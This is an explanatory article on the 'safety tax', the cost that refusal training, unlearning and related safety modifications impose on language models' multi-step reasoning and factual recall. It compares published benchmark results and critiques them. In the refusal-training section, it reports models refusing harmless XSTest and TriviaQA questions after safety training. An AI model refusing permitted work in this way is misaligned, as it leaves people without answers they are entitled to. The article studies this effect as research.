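# Why safety modifications to language models can damage multi-step reasoning more than factual recall

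## What counts as a safety modification, as reasoning and as recall?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then usually change the numbers inside the trained model to make it behave more safely, for example so that it declines to help with a crime or no longer has detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Any such change is a safety modification. It can also lower the model's scores on tasks unrelated to safety, and this loss of capability is called the safety tax.

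In some experiments, safety modifications lower scores on mathematics and other multi-step problems but barely change scores on tests of knowledge. Other experiments show the opposite pattern. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### How a transformer produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes up through the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers: it is the sum of the token's starting vector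 and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer makes two additions:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on the current token alone. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the feed-forward part combines what attention has gathered and adds associated knowledge from the model's parameters. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, and appends it to the text. A 500-token answer takes 500 such rounds, and each round after the first uses the model's own earlier output as input.

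A safety modification can act on a model's weights or its activations. Weights are the parameters that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text.

### Five kinds of safety modification

Refusal training changes a model's weights by training it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. This training may use imitation of the refusals, comparisons between better and worse answers (preference learning), or rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning).

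Unlearning changes a model's weights to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Developers specify a forget set, the data whose influence should disappear, and usually a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. They use unlearning to prevent harmful output, and also to erase copyrighted text and protect private data (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*). Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge in the forget set, so only losses outside that set count as safety tax.

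A circuit breaker changes a model's weights so that its internal states differ from their usual form when it begins to produce harmful content.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, and leaves the weights unchanged. The effect can be drastic. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and forced its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

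An adapter-based defence freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension limits the rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions in which it changes W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original.

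The five kinds of modification can overlap. For example, a developer can do refusal training with a LoRA adapter, so a difference between two published results may come from the training data, the size of the update, or both.

### Tests of reasoning, tests of recall, and mixtures

Multi-step reasoning means solving a problem whose answer depends on a chain of intermediate results, which the model usually writes out. Factual recall means producing a fact stored in the model's weights without consulting a source text.

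GSM8K is the easiest of the three common reasoning tests. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find how many she sold altogether. The solver first calculates the May figure, 48 / 2 = 24, and then the total, 48 + 24 = 72, so there is one intermediate result before the answer. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), standard GSM8K solutions take two to eight calculations, so a simple chain has one to seven intermediate results.

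MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and similar fields. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. A year's two papers have only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Solutions to both tests tend to be much longer than those in GSM8K. Both are usual tests for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to write a long reasoning trace before the answer. In the trace, the model may try an approach, check it and start over.

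The standard test of recall is TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. It originally came with documents containing the answers, but to measure recall, researchers leave the documents out, which makes the test "closed-book". SimpleQA, a newer set of short factual questions, serves the same purpose. An example of this kind of question is "Which sport made Michael Jordan famous?" To answer "basketball", the network still does a good deal of work across its layers, but it doesn't have to write down a partial result and build on it.

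MMLU and GPQA, two of the most widely reported benchmarks, fit neither category because many of their items need both a fact and an inference. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from world religions to abstract algebra, and GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For example, a question might ask how much of an 80-gram sample of iodine-131 remains after 24 days. The solver has to recall that the half-life is about eight days, then work out that 24 days is three half-lives, which leaves 10 grams. If a model answers incorrectly, we can't tell whether it lacked the fact or got the arithmetic wrong. It may also answer correctly by guessing, since both benchmarks are multiple choice with four options and random guessing scores 25%.

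MMLU and GPQA both test a mixture of recall and reasoning, though researchers often treat MMLU as a knowledge benchmark and GPQA as a reasoning benchmark. A steady MMLU average is weak evidence that recall is intact, since gains in some subjects can hide losses in others. A falling GPQA score may reflect lost knowledge of chemistry as easily as impaired reasoning.

### From "alignment tax" to "safety tax"

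The older term, "alignment tax", refers to the loss of ability caused by any training, including safety training, meant to bring a model into line with human wishes. It began as an informal expression (Young, 2026, *What Is the Alignment Tax?*). The experiments that gave the term a concrete meaning between 2021 and 2023 used models that are now long out of date, and they matter here as history.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, raised the concern that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones, and tested it with a very mild intervention. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before the user's text. On two tests of Python programming, this prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but noticeably raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether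 a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at all sizes, though changes in formatting affected them far more. The prompt is not a safety modification as defined here, because it only adds input. The team also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, which does count as one, and this also lowered Lambada scores slightly. They headed their discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", though the term "alignment bonus" has since mostly fallen out of use.

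*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported larger losses the next year. It described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it on human demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning on human preferences. Labellers much preferred the result, but scores fell on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a supplied passage) and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The team cared about the tax because it gives people an incentive to use the unaligned model.

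*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on data about helpfulness and harmlessness and tracked its other abilities as the reward rose. Reading comprehension and translation declined steadily. Common-sense question answering improved at first and declined later, so whether the study found a gain or a loss on those tests depended on the amount of training. Of the remedies compared, averaging the weights from before and after training nearly always gave the best trade-off between reward and other abilities.

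Neither InstructGPT's evaluation nor Lin's included both a mathematics test and a closed-book test of facts. SQuAD and DROP supply the text that contains the answer, so a lower score on them doesn't show that a model has forgotten facts. The early literature showed that alignment training can reduce performance, but provided little evidence on whether it harms reasoning more than recall.

Huang, Hu and colleagues introduced the term "safety tax" in *Safety Tax* (2025), where they trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and saw their accuracy on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA fall. The term has since been defined in several ways. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, which excludes any loss of recall. Wang and colleagues include conversation and coding as well, but their definition also says the sacrifice is inevitable.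 That goes beyond the evidence, because Askell's larger models had already improved at programming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises measuring safety and usefulness together instead of presuming a loss. A definition used to compare reasoning with recall has to cover any capability and allow for a tax of zero.

### The claim under examination

Huang and colleagues count all three of their benchmarks as measures of "reasoning accuracy", and none tests recall. The results therefore cannot show that reasoning degrades more than other capabilities, although Young credits them with showing this. Comparing reasoning with recall requires testing both on the same model, before and after the same change.

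Stated precisely, the claim is that under the same safety modification a model loses a larger share of its original score on multi-step reasoning than on factual recall. The share is

relative loss = (score before − score after) / score before

A model that drops from 80 to 60 on GSM8K and from 40 to 30 on TriviaQA has lost 20 points on one and 10 on the other, but a quarter of its score on both. Equal relative losses like these count against the claim that reasoning suffers more than recall, and so does a larger relative loss on recall. If a score rises, the relative loss is negative. On multiple-choice tests, the formula also needs a correction for guessing, because a model that has lost all the tested ability still scores about 25% on four-option questions.

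The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion, as the InstructGPT figures show. SQuAD mostly requires finding a phrase in the passage. DROP requires more reasoning. For example, one item lists the percentage of a city's population in each age group, and the model has to work out which group is second largest. The table compares the largest GPT-3 with the version trained by reinforcement learning without pretraining text mixed in. "Few-shot" prompts included solved examples, and "zero-shot" prompts did not.

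| Test and prompt | GPT-3 | After training | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 17.80 | 26% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 7.49 | 21% |
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 20.62 | 32% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 14.45 | 52% |

SQuAD loses more points than DROP under both prompts. As a share of the original score, SQuAD loses slightly more when the prompt includes solved examples, and DROP loses far more when it doesn't. Part of the zero-shot loss may come from the form of the answers, since both tests score word overlap with a short reference answer, and a model trained to talk like an assistant may answer at greater length unless examples show it what to do. Ouyang and colleagues also cut off every answer at the first line break, which left little room for written reasoning. Measured by share, whether DROP, the test closer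 to reasoning, held up better than SQuAD therefore depends on the prompt, even with the same two models.

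## How much reasoning does refusal training cost?

The loss in reasoning ability from refusal training ranges from nothing measurable to most of a model's mathematics score. The largest recorded losses come from imitation training on short, identical refusals, and the smallest from reinforcement learning.

### The experiment behind the term "safety tax"

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its developers had built it by training an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked problems with long reasoning traces, which raised its mathematics scores but also made it much more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues tried to restore the refusals by training the model to imitate 1,000 examples, adjusting all its weights over five passes through the set.

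The researchers did the refusal training twice, with different examples. DirectRefusal, a dataset they assembled themselves, pairs every harmful question with the same one-line reasoning trace, "I should not answer this question!", and a polite refusal. The SafeChain examples have long traces that vary with the question. In one, a request for classified details of FBI investigations leads to six paragraphs about the user's motives, the law and the wording of the reply before the refusal.

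The harmful score in the table is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by an automatic classifier.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct (chat model) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning model) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 0.80 |
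| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost two-thirds of its AIME score, almost half of its MATH-500 score, and 69% of its GPQA score after correction for guessing. It then scored below the original chat model on all three tests, so the damage went beyond undoing the reasoning training. SafeChain reduced scores much less, by 5% on MATH-500, 21% on GPQA after the same correction, and a quarter on AIME, or three problems. However, the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

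Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198, but it also reduced the model's harmful score only from 50.70 to 42.10. With SafeChain, LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.50 to 30.50. Huang and colleagues concluded that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning. But LIMO32B got worse at reasoning without getting safer, so its result isn't a trade-off.

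Since none of the three tests measures pure recall, the same training may have damaged recall just as much.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal again, and its MATH-500 score fell from 92.6 to 74.4, a loss of 18 points compared with 43 in the first experiment. GPQA fell to 35.4, almost exactly as before. GSM8K has easier problems than MATH-500, but its score fell by a larger share, from 94.1 to 58.1. On the smaller s1.1-7B, MATH-500 fell from 81.4 to 10.2.

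When Xie and colleagues also increased the number of examples from 100 to 600, the 7B model's reasoning accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. Only ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average rate of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. Much of the reasoning loss may therefore have come with very little extra safety. When the team had the model rewrite the examples in its own words and trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, the MATH-500 score stayed at 80.8 and the safety rate still reached 98.7%.

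The models may have lost some of the points by refusing to answer. After DirectRefusal training, the 7B model refused about half of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from none before. Those questions sound dangerous, so a geometry problem should trigger fewer refusals, but neither team reports how often the models refused the mathematics questions.

### The dispute over SafeChain

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had come to a different conclusion in *SafeChain*, reporting that training on their SafeChain dataset made models safer, preserved their reasoning and might even improve it. To build the dataset, they took 50,000 requests, some harmful and some harmless, and had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer each one five times. They kept a request only if an automatic classifier judged all five answers safe, then picked one of the answers at random. This left 40,000 examples.

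For comparison, a second dataset, WJ-40K, pairs the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that writes no reasoning trace. Two small DeepSeek reasoning models were trained on each dataset. HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench are programming tests. The last row gives the percentage of safe answers to the harmful requests in the StrongReject test.

| Test | R1-7B before | SafeChain | WJ-40K | R1-8B before | SafeChain | WJ-40K |
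|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
| StrongReject (safe) | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 98.1 |

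With SafeChain, eight of the twelve mathematics and programming scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The gains may not reflect real improvement. R1-8B solved 13 AIME problems, up from 5, while R1-7B solved 10, down from 12, which looks more like noise than learning. On HumanEval, R1-7B gained about as much from GPT-3.5's short answers as from SafeChain. Short replies to safety prompts are unlikely to teach programming, so the original score probably understated the model's ability. The team always took the most probable next token, which can make these models repeat themselves, and corrected for this only on the programming tests, so the mathematics baselines may also be too low.

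The evidence that there was no large loss is more convincing, because scores on MATH-500, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench hardly changed in either model. After training on WJ-40K, which pairs the same requests with answers that have no reasoning trace, both models lost more than half their score on LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems.

Huang and colleagues wrote that their results contradict this finding, but the two experiments differed in training data and models. Huang's team used 1,000 SafeChain examples, all with harmful requests, so every trace the model imitated ended in a refusal, whereas many traces in the full dataset lead to a helpful answer. Jiang and colleagues tested only DeepSeek models, and the one DeepSeek model in Huang's experiment answered just two fewer GPQA questions correctly after training. Huang's team suspected that examples from a related model do less harm.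 Both teams found that SafeChain does little damage to reasoning in DeepSeek models and makes them only somewhat safer. The losses they disagree about occurred in s1.1-32B and LIMO32B, which Jiang's team didn't test.

### Preference learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline.

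A setting called beta controls the balance between following the preferences and staying close to that copy. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of beta, from 0.0005 to 0.1, starting from a fresh copy each time. He treats a higher beta as stronger pressure to align, but in the usual derivation of DPO, beta multiplies the penalty for moving away from the original model, which suggests the opposite. The settings can still be compared under either interpretation.

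Pollanen measured ability with short probes, three of them on logic. Each probe compares the probabilities the model gives to a correct answer and a wrong one, and a positive score means the correct answer is more probable. He compared these scores with the preference margin, which measures how strongly the trained model favours preferred answers over rejected ones. In LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the margin and the logic score was −0.91 across the 13 settings, so a developer who chose the version with the highest margin would tend to get the one with the worst logic score.

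The correlation of −0.91 measures how consistent the relationship is, but not how much ability the model lost. LLaMA-2-7B did badly on the logic probes to begin with, with an average score of −0.95 at a beta of 0.01. The score stayed negative when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold, and he describes the model's logic as "frozen". The correlation therefore reflects small changes in an ability that the model barely had. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27.

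Mistral-7B also scored highest on GSM8K at a beta of 0.02, where its logic score was −0.02, down from +0.15 at 0.012. Pollanen calls this logic score "strongly negative" and takes the result as a case of a benchmark hiding damage to reasoning. But −0.02 is close to zero, and well above the −0.40 at the lowest beta. The logic probes also vary a lot between runs. At a beta of 0.01, the main run scored +0.04, while five runs averaged +0.29. GSM8K is the only one of these measures that requires a worked solution, so the result counts as a gain in multi-step reasoning.

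Pollanen did find lasting harm in another experiment. He trained Mistral-7B at a beta of 0.02 and then again at 0.01, and its logic score averaged −0.12 over five runs, compared with +0.29 for training at 0.01 alone. The models trained at both values had twice as many training steps, which could also explain the difference. None of the probes tests recall, and the experiment varied the strength of preference training, so it can't isolate the effect of safety examples.

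### Reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues used only imitation and left open whether reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers, harms reasoning as much. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a version of reinforcement learning meant to avoid the safety tax entirely.

The method first trains the model to imitate 100 examples in which a model checks a request for harmful intent before refusing. It then selects training prompts that are moderately difficult for the model being trained. In the main stage, a grader gives four separate scores: one for an explicit safety assessment in the reasoning trace, one for the absence of harmful content, one for agreement between the trace and the answer, and one for useful advice. The training also includes mathematics, programming and general problems with checkable answers, as well as harmless requests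 that the model should answer.

The last component concerns the weight updates themselves. Each step computes a safety gradient g_s, the direction of change that helps safety most, and a reasoning gradient g_r. If their dot product is negative, the safety update would harm reasoning, and the method removes the conflicting part:

corrected g_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

For example, if reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−1, 2), the corrected safety update is (0, 2). The correction protects reasoning only for very small steps, and only on problems like those in the training batch. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss is at most a sum that grows with the square of the step size.

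They tested the method on DeepSeek reasoning models of three sizes.

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.00 → 33.33 | 56.67 → 56.67 | 66.67 → 70.00 |
| MATH-500 | 79.80 → 77.80 | 92.80 → 93.06 | 94.00 → 93.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.25 → 13.86 | 39.76 → 33.73 | 50.00 → 51.20 |
| HumanEval | 65.24 → 71.95 | 89.63 → 90.24 | 88.41 → 90.24 |
| MMLU | 41.41 → 40.02 | 48.62 → 50.41 | 67.65 → 64.55 |

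The 7B model's rate of safe answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Its mathematics scores hardly changed, but the claim to have eliminated the safety tax is too strong, because the model solved ten fewer of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems, a 15% drop in its score. Without the correction to the gradients, that score was slightly lower, at 32.53, and without the reasoning problems it was 30.13.

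Because the method includes practice in mathematics and programming, its results can't isolate the effect of safety training. The simpler methods in the same study are more informative. The team also trained the models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded them only for safe responses. The 7B model's MATH-500 score fell from 92.8 to 91.8, and it solved one fewer AIME problem. The 14B model's MATH-500 score fell from 94.0 to 92.8, with no loss on AIME. Even without special protection for reasoning, reinforcement learning reduced these models' mathematics performance far less than DirectRefusal reduced that of s1.1-32B.

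The training method doesn't fully explain the loss, though. Sun's team also trained the 7B model to imitate STAR-1, a set of 1,000 requests with traces of reasoning about how safety policies apply to each, and the model lost only 2.4 points on MATH-500. s1.1-7B lost 27 points when Xie's team trained it on the same dataset. The two teams used different models, training settings and limits on answer length.

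### Recall and reasoning in the same models

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of reasoning and recall. The study examined whether models refuse dangerous questions and unanswerable ones by the same internal process, and it also tested the trained models' general abilities. For safety training, Son, Kim and colleagues trained three ordinary chat models on FalseReject, a dataset meant to teach models to refuse unsafe requests without also refusing safe ones. They adjusted all the weights, using a learning rate 25 times lower than Huang's.

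The table compares their results with those of Xie's and Sun's teams. The last column corrects for guessing on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer options. A negative share means a gain. Only TriviaQA is strictly a test of recall.

| Model and training | Reasoning test | Share lost | Knowledge test | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FalseReject (Son and colleagues) | GSM8K 65.50 → 50.34 | 23% | TriviaQA 63.07 → 48.50 | 23% |
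| Qwen2.5-7B, FalseReject (Son and colleagues) | GSM8K 62.62 → 71.11 | −14% | TriviaQA 45.25 → 39.48 | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FalseReject (Son and colleagues) | GSM8K 47.58 → 50.87 | −7% | TriviaQA 68.23 → 45.49 | 33% |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | MATH-500 81.4 → 10.2 | 87% | MMLU-Pro 28.7 → 11.5 | 92% |
| DeepSeek 7B, STAR-1 (Sun and colleagues) | MATH-500 92.8 → 90.4 | 3% | MMLU 48.62 → 43.91 | 20% |
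| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO (Sun and colleagues) | MATH-500 92.8 → 91.8 | 1% | MMLU 48.62 → 43.91 | 20% |
| DeepSeek 14B, STAR-1 (Sun and colleagues) | MATH-500 94.0 → 88.6 | 6% | MMLU 67.65 → 65.90 | 4% |
| DeepSeek 14B, GRPO (Sun and colleagues) | MATH-500 94.0 → 92.8 | 1% | MMLU 67.65 → 64.55 | 7% |

These figures don't support the claim that refusal training harms reasoning more than recall. TriviaQA scores fell in all three of Son's models, while GSM8K scores fell only in Llama, by the same share as TriviaQA. Sun's study compares six training methods at three model sizes. MMLU scores fell by a larger share than MATH-500 scores in 12 of those 18 cases, and by a larger share than LiveCodeBench scores also in 12. The most extreme case is the 14B model trained with Alpha-Align, another reinforcement learning method, whose score fell 39% on MMLU and 3% on MATH-500.

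Lower knowledge scores may reflect refusals rather than forgotten facts. Son and colleagues counted refusals separately from wrong answers, and Gemma's refusals on TriviaQA rose from 12% of questions to 42%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 78% both before and after, so it could probably still have answered most of the questions it newly refused. Qwen's accuracy on answered questions rose from 60% to 66%, while Llama's fell from 76% to 72%, so only Llama shows a sign of lost knowledge. The MMLU-Pro result is also an unreliable measure of lost knowledge. Another safety dataset in Xie's study left s1.1-7B with 4.3%, well below chance, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer.

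Son's team doesn't give refusal rates for GSM8K, so refusals could explain part of Llama's lower score there too. They also limited answers to 256 tokens, which can cut off a worked solution, so a model that learned to write more briefly could gain points without reasoning any better.

The effect of safety training also depends on the model's earlier training. Son's team first trained some models to admit when they don't know an answer, which lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 65.50 to 42.30. Safety training on FalseReject then raised it by 24 points, to 66.57, whereas the same safety training lowered the original Llama's score by 15 points.

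## What do unlearning and circuit breakers damage?

The effect of unlearning and circuit breakers on a model's mathematical ability can range from no damage to being unable to finish any problem. Much of the difference comes from the retain set, the examples used in training to preserve the model's existing behaviour. These methods also damage factual recall, especially of facts closely related to the ones the model is meant to forget.

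### How RMU and NPO remove knowledge

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) appeared in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of four-option questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. RMU works on the vectors that one layer, partway up the network, produces for each token. The developer first draws a random vector u and multiplies it by a constant c. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two losses:

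forget loss = average of |h_new − c·u|² over the forget set

retain loss = average of |h_new − h_old|² over the retain set

total = forget loss + γ × retain loss

h_old is the layer's vector in the original model, and h_new is its vector in the model being trained. If the vectors had only two numbers, a sentence about a virus might give (1, 2) in the original model. With a target c·u of (6, 8), the forget loss for that sentence starts at 5² + 6² = 61 and falls to zero when the vector reaches (6, 8). For a sentence in the retain set, the loss starts at zero and grows if the vector moves. The constant γ sets the weight of this retain loss relative to the forget loss.

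After training, text about viruses produces a vector at that layer that is unrelated to viruses. The layers above then receive no useful information, so the model can't answer the question.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works on the model's output instead. It resembles DPO without the preferred answers. Training treats the forget set as rejected answers and makes them less probable than they were in the original model.

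### The cost to reasoning models

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan et al., 2025) applied both methods to reasoning models. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with WMDP as the target. A lower WMDP score means more successful unlearning, and 25% is chance level. R²MU is the paper's extension of RMU.

| Model and method | WMDP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU |
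|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, before | 75.73 | 53.33 | 93.80 | 50.00 | 73.35 |
| RMU | 30.64 | 33.30 | 72.85 | 40.50 | 68.22 |
| R²MU, no reasoning data | 31.04 | 6.67 | 26.20 | 17.70 | 68.23 |
| R²MU | 30.71 | 50.00 | 91.00 | 48.00 | 68.44 |
| Llama-8B, before | 61.82 | 33.33 | 86.00 | 38.88 | 53.00 |
| RMU | 30.71 | 26.00 | 86.40 | 36.00 | 46.00 |
| R²MU, no reasoning data | 32.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.55 |
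| R²MU | 30.87 | 33.30 | 84.20 | 40.40 | 46.36 |

RMU's effect on the Qwen model is one of the clearest cases of a safety modification harming reasoning more than knowledge. The model lost 38% of its AIME score and 22% of its MATH-500 score. After correction for guessing, it also lost 38% of its GPQA score but only 11% of its MMLU score.

In the Llama model, by contrast, the MATH-500 score rose slightly, while the MMLU score fell by 7 points, or 25% after correction for guessing. AIME and GPQA scores each fell by about a fifth, but those losses amount to roughly two AIME problems and six GPQA questions. The same method, aimed at the same knowledge, had hurt mathematics more than MMLU in the other model.

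Some of the MMLU loss may be intended, because MMLU subjects such as virology and computer security overlap with WMDP. Wang's team also repeated the unlearning with STAR-1, the set of safety-related requests and reasoning traces, as the forget set, which helps separate intended from unintended loss. Llama's MMLU score then fell by only 2.9 points, so overlap could account for over half of its earlier loss. Qwen's fell to 68.44, almost exactly as far as before, so overlap can explain little of its loss.

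Qwen's mathematics scores were also nearly identical in the two experiments, at 33.30 both times on AIME and 72.85 and 72.20 on MATH-500. The forget sets had little in common, so the damage probably came from the way RMU changed the model rather than from the particular knowledge it removed.

NPO reduced the Qwen model's AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA scores to zero. The model must have stopped giving usable answers, because a model that reasoned badly but still picked options would have scored near chance on GPQA. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning is more fragile than recall.

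### Reasoning traces in the retain set

RMU also failed to remove all of the targeted knowledge from these models. Even when the final answer was wrong, the reasoning trace often contained that knowledge. An automatic judge found relevant facts or hints in 20% of Llama's traces on WMDP questions and 31% of Qwen's.

To address both problems, R²MU adds two losses to those of RMU. The first pushes the model's vectors for reasoning traces about the forget set towards the random target too. To get these traces, the method splits each forget-set text into segments and prompts the model to write a reasoning trace about each one. The second loss, like RMU's retain loss, penalises any change in the model's vectors, but it applies to traces from LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with worked reasoning by DeepSeek-R1.

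With only the first loss, leakage in the traces almost disappeared, but Qwen's MATH-500 score dropped to 26.20 and Llama's to zero (see table). Adding the LIMO traces brought the scores back to 91.00 and 84.20, close to where they began. Wang and colleagues also varied the weight on the LIMO loss, which protects reasoning, for Llama, and its MATH-500 score rose from 40.0 at a weight of 0.25 to 84.2 at a weight of 1.

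MMLU scores hardly changed across these methods. Qwen scored 68.22 after RMU, 68.23 after R²MU without the LIMO traces and 68.44 with them. The traces restored reasoning but not the knowledge that RMU had damaged. When reasoning is measured by MATH-500, full R²MU therefore damages knowledge more than reasoning, the reverse of the claimed pattern. Qwen lost 3% on MATH-500 and 10% on MMLU, and Llama lost 2% and 24%.

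These results point to a gap in the usual retain set. The original RMU used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the retain loss only penalises changes to vectors for text in the retain set. A long reasoning trace looks very different from an encyclopaedia article. It is written in the first person, includes algebra, and changes direction with words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A weight update can therefore shift the vectors for reasoning traces while leaving those for encyclopaedia articles in place.

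LIMO contains only mathematics, but it also raised Qwen's score on the science questions in GPQA from 17.70 to 48.00. So the traces seem to protect both the model's mathematics and its general ability to write a long trace and reach an answer. A retain set of ordinary prose can still work, since RMU alone left Llama's MATH-500 score intact.

Differences in test format may also explain part of the contrast with MMLU. After R²MU without the LIMO traces, Llama scored 0% on GPQA and 45.55% on MMLU, although both tests have four options. A model that never produces a readable answer can't score 45.55% on a test that requires one. Evaluators often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four option letters, without having the model write an answer. If Wang's team did so, part of the apparent gap between reasoning and knowledge arises because the reasoning tests require long, coherent text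 and MMLU doesn't.

### When the reasoning trace collapses

R²MU does worse on questions about the forgotten material itself. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) tested it on R-TOFU, a benchmark built around invented authors. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on these authors' biographies, then had it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

The unlearned model's answers revealed none of the forgotten facts, but its reasoning collapsed on 95%, 100% and 99.3% of the questions about those authors. In one example, the trace turned into scattered words and line breaks, and the model never ended the trace or gave an answer. This outcome is unsurprising because the first of R²MU's added losses moves the vectors for traces about the forget set to a random place without teaching the model what to write instead. *GUARD* (2026) similarly criticizes R²MU and related methods for disrupting traces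 without building a safe and natural replacement.

Wang's team would have missed this failure because their judge counted a trace as successfully unlearned if its content was irrelevant to the question, and a string of random words is irrelevant. Collapsed traces could therefore have contributed to their near-zero leakage rates.

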